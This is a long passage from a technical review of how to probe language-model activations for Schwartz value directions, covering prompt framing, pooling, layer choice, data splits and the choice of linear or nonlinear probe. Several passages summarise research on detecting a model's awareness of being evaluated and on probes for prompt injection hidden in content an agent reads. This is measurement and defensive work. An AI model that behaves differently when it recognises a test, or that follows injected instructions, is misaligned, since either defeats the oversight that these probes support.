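Using texts about other values as the comparison can build opposition between values into the data. If the comparison texts for benevolence express power and those for power express benevolence, one direction is exactly the negative of the other, so their cosine is −1 whatever the model represents. Comparing each value with all nine others is fairer. With equal numbers of texts for each value, this gives the same angles as subtracting the average of the ten directions from each one.

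### How much the wording matters

Even with good labels and matched texts, a direction may depend on how the researcher phrased the prompts. The most thorough test of this so far, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), examines how much the choice of prompt affects measurements of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure this awareness by taking the difference in mean activations between prompts explicitly framed as evaluations and prompts that read as ordinary use.

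He wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation, such as a trial that an oversight team watches live, and six ways of describing ordinary use, such as a private chat or an agent halfway through a job. Crossing them gave 36 pairs of framings. He used the same task text in every framing, so that only the framing could cause differences between the 36 directions.

For each pair of framings, he computed the direction twice, from separate halves of the tasks, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.9995. More tasks would hardly change the direction, since a single task already gave one with a cosine of 0.99 to that from the full set. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, while 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the description of ordinary use.

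Noël then scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts into testing and ordinary use. He based the score on the AUROC, the probability that the direction ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, and used the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in this score.

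Whether larger models appeared more aware depended on the framing. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Three framings that described evaluation identically but ordinary use differently gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two earlier studies disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within the full range of −0.99 to +0.94.

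With only four models, a correlation can easily be noise. But when Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the 400 test prompts, a framing that gave a rising trend on one half tended to give one on the other (an estimated reliability of 0.87). The sign also changed with the framing in two other model series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The exact figure of 0.8% is less certain because it comes from four models in one family and 36 framings that one person designed.

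More test prompts alone would not solve the problem, because different framings rank the models differently. Noël calculates that a sound comparison needs about nine framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as he measured in Qwen2.5, it also needs more test prompts, however many framings it uses. Details that papers often omit also had a large effect. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as which tokens to drop, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

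The test prompts were also flawed. A classifier that only counted words separated the "testing" prompts from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, because most of the "testing" prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. When Noël shuffled the labels that give a published direction its meaning, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

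None of these measurements involved values, and directions for benevolence or power may depend less on wording. But the same mechanism applies, because a difference in means includes everything that systematically differs between two sets of prompts. The effect is also large enough to be a concern, since the angle between different framings of a single concept was about twice the 36 degrees between neighbours on a ten-value circle.

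Differences in prompt style can look like differences between values if each value has its own style, but a single style used for all ten may become another part that their directions share. A researcher can write several framings, use each for all ten values, and compute a separate similarity matrix for each framing. A circle that appears in only one matrix probably comes from the prompt. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* drew its value instructions from 500 variants, made up of five templates with 100 rewordings each. Averaging over these variants reduces the influence of any one wording but does not show how much the directions differ between templates.

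### Which tokens to record

In most language models, a token's activation can include information only from that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can include information from the whole text.

The researcher should record activations at tokens where the property is present but the label is not stated. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe on those tokens would only need to recognise a word. They recorded just the unfinished statement, which was 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. For a tradition probe, the researcher should likewise leave out any instruction that names tradition. Bajwa and Poesio also dropped the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns, which made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training data and were identical in both classes.

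If the researcher keeps more than one token, pooling combines their activations into one vector:

- Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation.
- Mean pooling averages all of them.
- Max pooling takes the largest number in each coordinate.
- Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token.

Mean pooling can weaken a signal that only a few tokens carry. In an extreme case from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the two examples in each pair contain the same claim and differ only in whether "Yes" or "No" follows it.

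The activations before the last token are identical and cancel, so mean pooling gives the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. In a 20-token claim, the difference shrinks to a twentieth. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* confirmed this on 5,030 claims. Long texts therefore count for less than short ones in the average direction.

Last-token pooling can also fail badly. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), probes on Qwen2.5-14B's activations sorted banking questions with 34% accuracy using the last token and 85% using the mean. For predicting the next token, the last token gave 91% and the mean 54%. The best method can vary even between related concepts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that last-token pooling worked best for environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. Attention probes, which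 learn their pooling weights, raised too many false alarms on long texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

To study preferences, Gilg and colleagues recorded activations at a token on the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. On Gemma, three such positions predicted utilities almost equally well, while averaging over the words of the task did worse. Comparing the ten values requires using the same token positions and the same pooling for all of them. Otherwise, a low cosine between two values may only reflect differences in how the researcher recorded them.

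### Which layer to record

The direction for a concept can change considerably from layer to layer. Henry measured this across 29 models and 17 concepts. He divided each model's layers into regions around the points where the two classes were furthest apart, and found that the difference in means at the first and last layers of a region had an average cosine of 0.285. Two directions computed from separate halves of the same data at one layer had a cosine of about 0.97, so sampling noise explains little of the change. The gap between the two cosines somewhat exaggerates the change, because he measured the 0.97 where the classes were furthest apart, and directions at the start of a region are noisier.

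Henry also tested whether it is better to remove the direction after it has stopped rotating. In 69% of cases, removing it just after a region suppressed the concept more than removing it at the point of greatest separation. But compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, removal at the layer after the region was more effective only 53% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The benefit seems to come from using a later layer, not from finding the exact point where rotation stops.

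Gilg and colleagues found a similar change in Gemma. Probes in the early layers could predict utilities, but their directions were almost at right angles to those from the later layers. From about layer 26 onwards, the directions largely agreed. All ten value directions should therefore come from the same layer. If the benevolence direction comes from layer 8 and the universalism direction from layer 20 because each probe scored best there, the cosine between them depends on both how the values relate and how directions rotate between the layers.

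Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates a probe's reported accuracy, just as it inflates the match with a target geometry. On 100 test texts, the score of a probe that has learned nothing typically varies by about 5 percentage points around 50%. With one such probe at each of 16 layers, the best would score about 59% on average if their scores were independent.

Researchers usually divide the data into three parts. They train probes on the first, use the second to choose the layer, tokens and pooling, and test the final choice once on the third. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to train their probe, 1,000 to set the strength of its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and 1,000 to test it. They also used held-out data to choose the layer and token.

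Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty even without this bias. Reblitz-Richardson points out that a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The best layer is often uncertain too. When Noël resampled the test items for one published set of directions, the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the model's depth. If a paper reports only "layer 15", many other layers may work nearly as well.

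### Keeping near-copies on one side of the split

A random split into training and test sets works only if the examples are independent. Value datasets often contain paraphrases, several answers to one question and many texts from one template. If "Maya cooked for her ill neighbour" is in the training set and "Maya made dinner for the sick man next door" is in the test set, a probe can classify the second correctly by recognising the story.

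The researcher should therefore group related examples and assign whole groups to training or testing. Both texts of a contrast pair belong in the same group, along with all their paraphrases. Noël grouped his 400 test prompts by their main text when he trained the word-counting classifier. Only five were repeats, and grouping lowered the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993. The effect could be much larger in a dataset that a model expanded from a few handwritten examples.

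Abootorabi and colleagues obtained about 25,500 pairs from at most 9,324 Touché arguments, so many arguments must appear under more than one value. A split by rows could put the same argument in the training data for benevolence and the test data for universalism. Two values that share texts will also have similar means, which affects the geometry. Abootorabi and colleagues removed this overlap by repeating their analysis on a subset of texts with only one label.

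Grouping prevents copying but does not show whether the probe works on new kinds of text. For that, the researcher can leave out a whole category at a time:

- Leaving out a topic, such as health or education, tests whether the probe depends on subject matter.
- Leaving out a source, for example by training on political arguments and testing on questionnaire items, tests whether it depends on genre.
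- Leaving out a template, or one of the strategies for writing neutral answers, tests whether it depends on phrasing.

Bajwa and Poesio, for example, trained their sycophancy probe on claims about cities, translations, companies and general facts, and tested it on arithmetic.

Pairwise choices need to be split by option, so that no option in the test set appears in training. If a kayak is paired with a mug in training and with a flat in testing, a probe can memorise that the kayak is popular and predict the second choice without having learned anything general about preference. Held-out pairs are enough to check whether utilities are consistent, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but a probe also needs to be tested on options it has not seen in training. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on a separate set of tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices.

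No train-test split can fix a dataset in which each value comes from only one source. If all the hedonism texts are restaurant reviews and all the security texts are political speeches, the probe can separate the values by genre, and holding out a source removes every example of a value. The researcher then has to collect restaurant reviews about security and political speeches about pleasure before training the probe.

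## Linear probes and the directions they return

Every probe in this section computes a score w·x + b from an activation x. The methods differ in how they choose w, and two standard methods can return very different directions from the same examples. The choice of method matters little if the goal is only to detect a value in text, but it can determine whether two values look unrelated or opposed in a comparison of ten directions with the value circle.

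### Six ways to choose the weights

The simplest direction is the difference in means,

d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations with and without the property. To classify a new text, one computes d·x and puts the cut-off halfway between the two groups' mean scores. There is nothing to tune. The difference in means is the natural choice for describing how activations change with a property, and for steering. Its weakness as a classifier is that it ignores how much activations vary within each group, so a coordinate that fluctuates wildly gets as much weight as a steady one with the same difference.

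Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this variation. Let C be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together within the groups. The weights are

w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This direction gives the largest gap between the groups' mean scores relative to the spread of scores within each group. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other classifier can do better on average. But C is hard to estimate. With 2,048 coordinates, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse, so researchers usually add a constant to its diagonal. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared LDA with the difference in means for steering two chat models. LDA did worse, probably because a reliable covariance estimate needs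 many more examples.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and chooses w and b to minimise

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2)|w|²

where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. The first term penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The second penalises large weights, and α sets its strength. Logistic regression is a good default for yes-or-no labels when accuracy on new texts is the aim, because it does not assume normal distributions. It does need the penalty. When there are more coordinates than examples, some direction almost always separates the training data perfectly, and without a penalty the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

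Ridge regression suits graded labels, such as the utilities of tasks or a rating of how strongly a text expresses security. It minimises

sum of (w·x + b − y)² + α|w|²

where y can now be any number. If X holds the activations, one per row, and both X and y have their means subtracted, the solution is w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The researcher picks α by testing several strengths on held-out data. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), for instance, tries 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Ridge regression also works with labels of 0 and 1, and when α is zero it then gives the same direction as LDA.

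A multi-output probe scores several values at once:

s = Wx + b

For ten values, W has ten rows, each holding the weights for one value, and s and b have ten entries each. If a text can express several values, each output should have its own yes-or-no or graded loss. A softmax makes the ten probabilities sum to 1, which suits texts that express exactly one value each. However, adding the same vector to all ten rows leaves every softmax probability unchanged, so the data alone do not determine the angles between rows. The usual penalty on large weights makes the rows sum to zero. If the rows also have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −0.11, whatever the model represents.

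Finally, a probe can learn from comparisons. If people or a model chose option x over option y, the probe models the probability of that choice as

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(x − y))

The constant b cancels. This form is best when the labels are choices rather than scores. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used a variant to judge which of two texts was better, for example more coherent. They showed a model both texts, completed the prompt once with "1" and once with "2", and recorded the activation at that last token each time. Before taking the difference, they subtracted the average activation for each answer to remove the difference between the two tokens themselves. On most of the models and datasets, the probes agreed with human judgements more often than the models' own answers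 did. The probes were also trained on human judgements, so the direction shows what people prefer, which may differ from what the model would choose.

In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) found a direction for pleasantness using almost no labels. They took pairs of everyday scenarios, such as a new toothbrush that feels soft and one that hurts the gums. They embedded each pair in both orders with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, subtracted one embedding from the other, and computed the first principal component, the direction along which these differences varied most. They used labels only to decide which end meant "more pleasant". Using this direction, they identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs, close to the 74.6% achieved by BERT-large, an older language model trained on the labelled data.

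Freire and colleagues concluded that the embeddings contain a reasonable utility function for human wellbeing, but the evidence for a general scale is weaker than that suggests. The 73.7% was the best result across 14 models and seven prompt templates, and a template that helped one model could hurt another. The scenarios in each pair were also written to differ in pleasantness, so it is less surprising that their embeddings differed mainly in pleasantness.

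### Weights and patterns

The weights that best predict a property generally do not point in the direction in which activations change with that property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field often took a large classifier weight as a sign that a brain area was involved in a task.

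In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though the second sensor records none of the signal. When the signal rises by one unit, the readings change by (1, 0).

They call (1, −1) an extraction filter and (1, 0) an activation pattern. A filter has to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and the value of an entry does not show which of the two it contributes to. In another of their examples, the group means differ only on the first sensor, but the LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2).

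Fortunately, a simple formula converts a probe's weights w into its pattern a:

a = Cov(x) w / Var(w·x)

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activations and Var(w·x) is the variance of the probe's scores. Dividing by the variance only changes the length of a. Up to that factor, each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, so the pattern describes how the activations change as the score rises. For LDA, or least squares without a penalty, a is exactly proportional to the difference in means, so there is no need to train a probe just to obtain the pattern.

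Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated data with 64 sensors, a known signal and a strong distractor. Patterns recovered from logistic regression had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The weights had a correlation of 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with the penalty on squared weights described above. A penalty on absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero, gave 0.65. Sparse weights may be easier to read, but they do not imply that the signal is confined to a few coordinates.

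### The same data, unrelated or opposed

For geometry, this difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that a researcher compares texts about universalism and texts about power with the same kind of neutral text. Universalism raises the mean of the first coordinate by 1 and power raises the mean of the second by 1. The mean differences are therefore

universalism: (1, 0)
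power: (0, 1)

Their dot product is zero, so their cosine is 0. By this measure the two values are unrelated.

Now suppose that, within every group of texts, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to sentence length. The covariance matrix is

C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

To invert it, one swaps the diagonal entries (here equal), changes the sign of the other two and divides everything by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Multiplying C⁻¹ by each mean difference gives the LDA weights:

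universalism: (1, −0.8) / 0.36 = (2.78, −2.22)
power: (−0.8, 1) / 0.36 = (−2.22, 2.78)

Lengths do not affect the cosine, so one can drop the 0.36. The dot product of (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1) is −1.6, and each vector has a squared length of 1.64. The cosine is −1.6/1.64 = −0.98, so the angle between them is about 167 degrees.

The opposition between these weights comes entirely from how sentence length moves both coordinates. The universalism probe subtracts the second coordinate to cancel the effect of length, and the power probe subtracts the first for the same reason. A researcher who compared the weights with Schwartz's theory would still report an almost perfect match, because universalism and power are exact opposites on the ten-value circle. If the covariance were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the same two mean differences would give weights with a cosine of +0.98, and the values would look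 nearly identical.

The LDA weights still classify better. With normal distributions and equal numbers of universalism and neutral texts, they correctly classify about 80% of the texts, compared with 69% for the difference in means. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the angles between weights reflect how the values relate.

Applying the conversion to each probe separately recovers the mean differences. For universalism, C multiplied by (2.78, −2.22) is (1, 0). But Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for several probes at once,

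A = Cov(x) W Cov(s)⁻¹

where each column of W holds one probe's weights (so this W has columns where the multi-output probe had rows) and Cov(s) is the covariance matrix of their scores. Here it gives the patterns (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which have a cosine of +0.98. The joint formula answers a different question, namely how activations change when one score rises and the other stays fixed. To compare converted weights with mean differences, the researcher should convert each probe by itself, using the covariance of that probe's own training activations.

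### How penalties and scaling change the direction

Most published probes have a penalty, and their directions lie somewhere between the LDA weights and the difference in means. The reason is visible in the formulas. Ridge regression on yes-or-no labels gives a direction proportional to

(C + αI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

if one measures α on the same scale as the covariance. When α is zero, this is LDA. When α is very large, C hardly matters, and the direction approaches the difference in means. Logistic regression also approaches the difference in means under a heavy penalty. In the example with universalism and power, the penalty alone moves the two values from opposed to nearly unrelated:

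| Penalty α | Cosine between universalism and power | Accuracy for universalism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.98 | 80% |
| 1 | −0.69 | 76% |
| 10 | −0.14 | 70% |
| 100 | −0.02 | 69% |

Researchers normally choose the penalty for each probe by the probe's accuracy on held-out data. This is sensible for ten separate classifiers, but it makes the directions harder to compare in a similarity matrix, since the benevolence direction may end up close to a difference in means and the power direction close to LDA. For studying geometry, it is better to use one penalty for all ten values and show how the matrix changes with weaker and stronger penalties.

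Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. Without it, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a penalised probe. The researcher should compute the means and standard deviations on the training data only, and apply them unchanged to the test data.

Dividing by the standard deviations also changes angles. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 10, and two values have mean differences of (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Their cosine is 0.98. After standardisation, the differences are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the cosine is 0. The raw cosine mostly reflects the second coordinate because its scale is larger, while the standardised cosine gives both coordinates equal weight. Choosing between them is part of the wider problem of measuring the fit to a target.

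To convert the weights of a probe trained on standardised activations to the original coordinates, one divides each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. For a mean difference, one multiplies by the standard deviation instead. Standardising changes the final weights of LDA, least squares or logistic regression in the original coordinates only when training includes a penalty, so a paper that reports cosines between weights needs to give both the penalty and the scaling. All ten probes should use the same standard deviations, even if each has its own training set.

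### How large the gap is in language models

In real activations, the weights and patterns differ greatly. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained logistic regression probes on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied individual activations from the models' step-by-step answers into runs where the model had to answer at once. The probes predicted whether each copied activation would produce the right answer.

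Across 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers of each model, the converted patterns were almost identical to the differences in means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the patterns was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or roughly 73 and 77 degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas had standardised the activations and carefully chosen the strength of the penalty, so poor practice does not explain the difference between weights and patterns.

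The weights were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. Any two versions of a probe shared most of their training questions, but the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, which is nearly the angle between neighbours on the ten-value circle.

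The choice between logistic regression weights and differences in means can affect a conclusion about structure. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) probed five models for six properties of a prompt, such as whether it presents the question as a test, as high-stakes or as coming from an expert. The logistic regression weights for the six properties were nearly at right angles, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06 in every model. But when they analysed the differences in means, a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance.

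They interpret the shared component as a signal that someone has modified the prompt, and the nearly perpendicular weights as evidence that the six properties are independent. The properties may be independent, but the weights are weak evidence of that. Unrelated noise also gives cosines near zero, and each probe had only about 320 training examples. Each property's weights also came from the layer where its probe performed best. In Qwen3-14B, most properties peaked at layers 4 to 6 and audience expertise at layer 18, so rotation between layers could by itself make the directions look unrelated.

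The variance figure is also inconclusive, because one component can dominate just because one of the six mean differences is much longer than the others. Cosines between the mean differences at a single layer would be easier to interpret, both before and after subtracting the average difference from each.

### Choosing an estimator

The right estimator depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

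| Claim | Suitable direction |
|---|---|
| Activations move this way when a text expresses the value | Difference in means, or weights converted to a pattern |
| The value can be detected in new texts | Logistic regression or LDA weights |
| Activations contain a graded score, such as a utility | Ridge regression weights |
| Activations predict choices between options | Weights trained on pairwise comparisons |
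| Adding the direction changes what the model writes | Difference in means as the first candidate, then a steering experiment |

Accuracy alone is seldom enough to choose between probing methods. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applied difference in means, a covariance-corrected version of it, and logistic regression to Llama-3.1-8B. All three cleanly separated cases where the model followed the user from cases where it followed a conflicting system prompt.

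For a claim about the value circle, the difference in means is usually the better main measure, because the claim concerns how activations change from one value to another. However, the difference in means also includes any other difference between the value texts and their neutral partners, such as emotion. LDA gives less weight to emotion if emotion also varies a lot within each group.

Researchers should therefore report the similarity matrix under at least two estimators, for example differences in means and LDA weights with a stated penalty. If both matrices fit the circle, the result does not depend on how the probe treats noise. If only the LDA weights fit, the pattern may come from the covariance, as in the example with universalism and power. If only the differences in means fit, the pattern may come from a style the value texts share, or the covariance estimate may be too noisy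 for the LDA weights to show a real circle.

Cosines from different estimators are not comparable. Suppose one paper reports a cosine of 0.5 between benevolence and universalism using differences in means, and another reports 0.1 for a different model using logistic regression weights. The difference in estimators alone could produce that gap, so the second model may not represent the two values as less related. Comparing the models requires applying the same estimator, penalty and scaling to both.

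### A current probe for all ten Schwartz values

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) built a multi-output value probe for *Model vs. User*, which studies what happens over a ten-turn conversation when a user pushes a model towards one value and the researchers steer it towards the opposite one. They needed a score for each value after every turn.

Their probe has the form s = Wx + b, with ten outputs, and reads the residual stream at the last token of the text. They trained it on three public datasets:

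| Dataset | Texts used | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 short scenarios | Whether the scenario expresses one named value |
| ValueEval (the Touché arguments) | 9,244 arguments | Which of 20 value categories lie behind the argument |
| FULCRA | 36,783 model-generated texts | A graded score for each of the ten values |

The labels from the three datasets had to fit a common format. For ValueEval, an argument counts as expressing one of the ten values if it is labelled with any of that value's subcategories. For FULCRA, Liscio and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Each ValueNet scenario has a label for only one value, so it trains only that value's output. The yes-or-no labels use the same loss as logistic regression. The graded labels use a Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few badly labelled texts have less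 influence. Each training batch draws equally from the three datasets.

They trained separate probes for three models and chose one layer for each:

| Model | Layer | AUROC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The AUROC applies to the yes-or-no labels, and the rank correlation compares the probe's scores with the graded labels. Liscio and colleagues consider these results reasonable given how subjective value labels are. They used the same held-out texts to choose the layer and to report the results, which slightly inflates them, although most middle and late layers did about equally well.

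The averages combine very different results for individual values. The rank correlation was about 0.80 for conformity and 0.75 for security, but 0.24 to 0.30 for power and 0.02 to 0.07 for achievement. Achievement still had an AUROC of 0.82 in all three models. The average error on its graded labels was also very small, so these labels probably vary too little for a rank correlation to be informative.

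The rank correlation averages only about 0.43 to 0.46 across the ten values, well below the overall figure of 0.65 or 0.66. The overall figure is probably higher because it pools all ten values, so a probe can raise it by learning that some values usually score higher than others, without ranking the texts correctly on any one value.

To compare opposing values in conversations, Liscio and colleagues subtracted one value's standardised score from its opposite's. Before any steering, all three models scored higher on universalism than on power and higher on self-direction than on security. When the user and the steering pushed towards opposite values, the side that matched the model's initial leaning won in 39 of 48 cases. The results for universalism and power are less certain because power is one of the values the probe measures least well.

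The held-out scores measure how well the probe recovers dataset labels from short, separate texts. Whether it works as well on the tenth turn of a conversation is untested, and Liscio and colleagues note that they did not check its readings of conversations against human judgements. The scores also do not show how closely a separate text encoder could match them, or whether the probe detects a value the model favours or one the text merely expresses.

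The probe could also reach an AUROC of 0.82 with almost any arrangement of the ten directions. The rows of W are trained weights, so their cosines would reflect both the relations between values and the covariance of the activations. Testing the circle with this probe would first require converting each row into a pattern. Comparing these patterns with a second set of directions, computed as differences in means from the same texts, would then show whether the arrangement depends on the estimator.

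## Nonlinear, distance and subspace probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of coordinates. Other probes can capture properties that depend on nonlinear combinations of coordinates, signals confined to a few tokens, or positions on a curve. Their extra capacity also makes it easier to fit patterns that the model does not contain. The main danger for value geometry is training a probe on the target itself, because the probe can then produce the value circle from activations that don't contain one.

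### Multilayer perceptrons

Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for texts about obeying rules and −1 for texts about breaking them, and its second is 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. Texts that favour conformity then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and texts that oppose it lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can separate the two groups. The two points in each group have opposite values of w·x, so both groups have the same average score for any weights w.

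A multilayer perceptron, the kind of small network that transformers also contain, adds an intermediate step:

h = max(0, Ux + c)
score = v·h + b

Each row of U produces one "hidden unit", and the maximum sets negative results to zero. Two hidden units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), solve the example because their sum is 2 for both texts that favour conformity and 0 for both that oppose it.

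With 2,048 coordinates and 64 hidden units, this probe has 131,201 parameters, compared with 2,049 for a linear probe. It also has no single direction. In the example, the score rises fastest along (1, 1) at one conformist text and along (−1, −1) at the other. These directions have a cosine of −1 even though both are for the same value, so a similarity matrix for ten such probes would have no clear meaning.

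An MLP is worth using if it clearly beats a linear probe on new data, which it rarely does in recent comparisons. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Linear probes on single layers had held-out AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.972, while MLPs on the same layers had 0.892 to 0.947. However, all the probes were trained for ten epochs at the same learning rate, and the larger ones might have done better with other settings.

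### Attention pooling

An attention probe has two vectors, q for choosing tokens and w for scoring them. For the activation x_j at token j,

weight of token j = e^(q·x_j) / sum of e^(q·x_k) over all tokens k
score = sum of (weight of token j) × (w·x_j) + b

If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is mean pooling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* treats both as cases of one procedure, which transforms and scores each token's activation and then aggregates the scores.

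Suppose one token in a 20-token text scores 4 and the rest score 0. Mean pooling gives 0.2. If q·x is 3 for that token and 0 for the others, attention pooling gives the token a weight of about 0.51, and the pooled score is about 2.1. Attention pooling is therefore most useful when a short phrase carries the value and the rest of the text is neutral.

Ten separately trained attention probes may attend to different tokens, which makes the cosines between their w vectors hard to interpret. Using one q for all ten values avoids this.

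### Performance on unfamiliar data

Extra probe capacity often helps on data like the training set but not on other data. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for high-stakes situations. On texts like those in training, attention pooling scored 0.996 and logistic regression on mean activations scored 0.993. On a different set of conversations, attention pooling scored 0.755 and logistic regression 0.774. Both still beat the two last-token probes, which scored about 0.69. Model size may matter too, since they cite an attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that reached about 0.96 on the same conversations.

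For a broader comparison, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were. On their scale, 1 means that the probe ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 means that it does no better than chance. These results are averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three question-answering datasets:

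| Probe | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer MLP | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Small transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Small transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, trained by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact ridge solution | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The MLP did best on data similar to its training data, but the linear probe trained by gradient descent did as well as the MLP when the training and test tasks differed. The two linear probes can represent the same functions, so the gap between them comes from how they were trained.

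The choice of activations mattered more than the choice of probe. Taking the MLP's input from the last layer instead of the middle one lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data and from 0.25 to −0.05 after training on summarisation. Using only the last response token instead of the average over the response lowered the original scores to 0.57 and 0.09. These results are for reliability, which is not a value, but they suggest testing other layers and pooling methods before trying a larger probe.

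### The structural probe

Distance probes detect relations between activations. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed one to find grammatical structure. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "tired nurses slept", "tired" depends on "nurses" and "nurses" depends on "slept", so "tired" and "slept" are two links apart.

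The probe is a matrix B that maps every activation to a new, usually shorter vector. For two words with activations x and y, it computes

|B(x − y)|²

by subtracting the activations, multiplying by B, squaring each entry of the result and adding the squares. Training adjusts B until these numbers are as close as possible to the tree distances for all pairs of words in the training sentences.

Squared distances suit trees well. If B places "tired" at (0, 0), "nurses" at (1, 0) and "slept" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the numbers of links between the words in the tree. The ordinary distance between "tired" and "slept" would be 1.41 instead of 2.

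On new sentences, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from BERT-large. It recovered 59.8% from a network with random weights applied to trained word embeddings, and linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%. Increasing B beyond 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the method, with 64 rows and standardised activations.

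This result is strong partly because one B had to work for thousands of sentences with differently shaped trees. The test sentences had their own trees, so memorising the training trees would not have been enough. The value circle, by contrast, is only one shape, with the same ten values in training and testing.

### How a distance probe can manufacture the circle

A researcher fits a distance probe to the value circle by choosing B so that the squared distance between texts about two values matches the squared distance between those values on the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the target is 0.38 for neighbouring values and 4 for opposite values.

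B needs at least two rows to produce a circle. With 2,048 coordinates per activation, two rows contain 4,096 adjustable numbers, or about 91 for each of the 45 pairs that ten values form. With 64 rows there are 131,072, or about 2,900 per pair. If the ten values are equally spaced on a circle, the 45 pairs have only five different distances.

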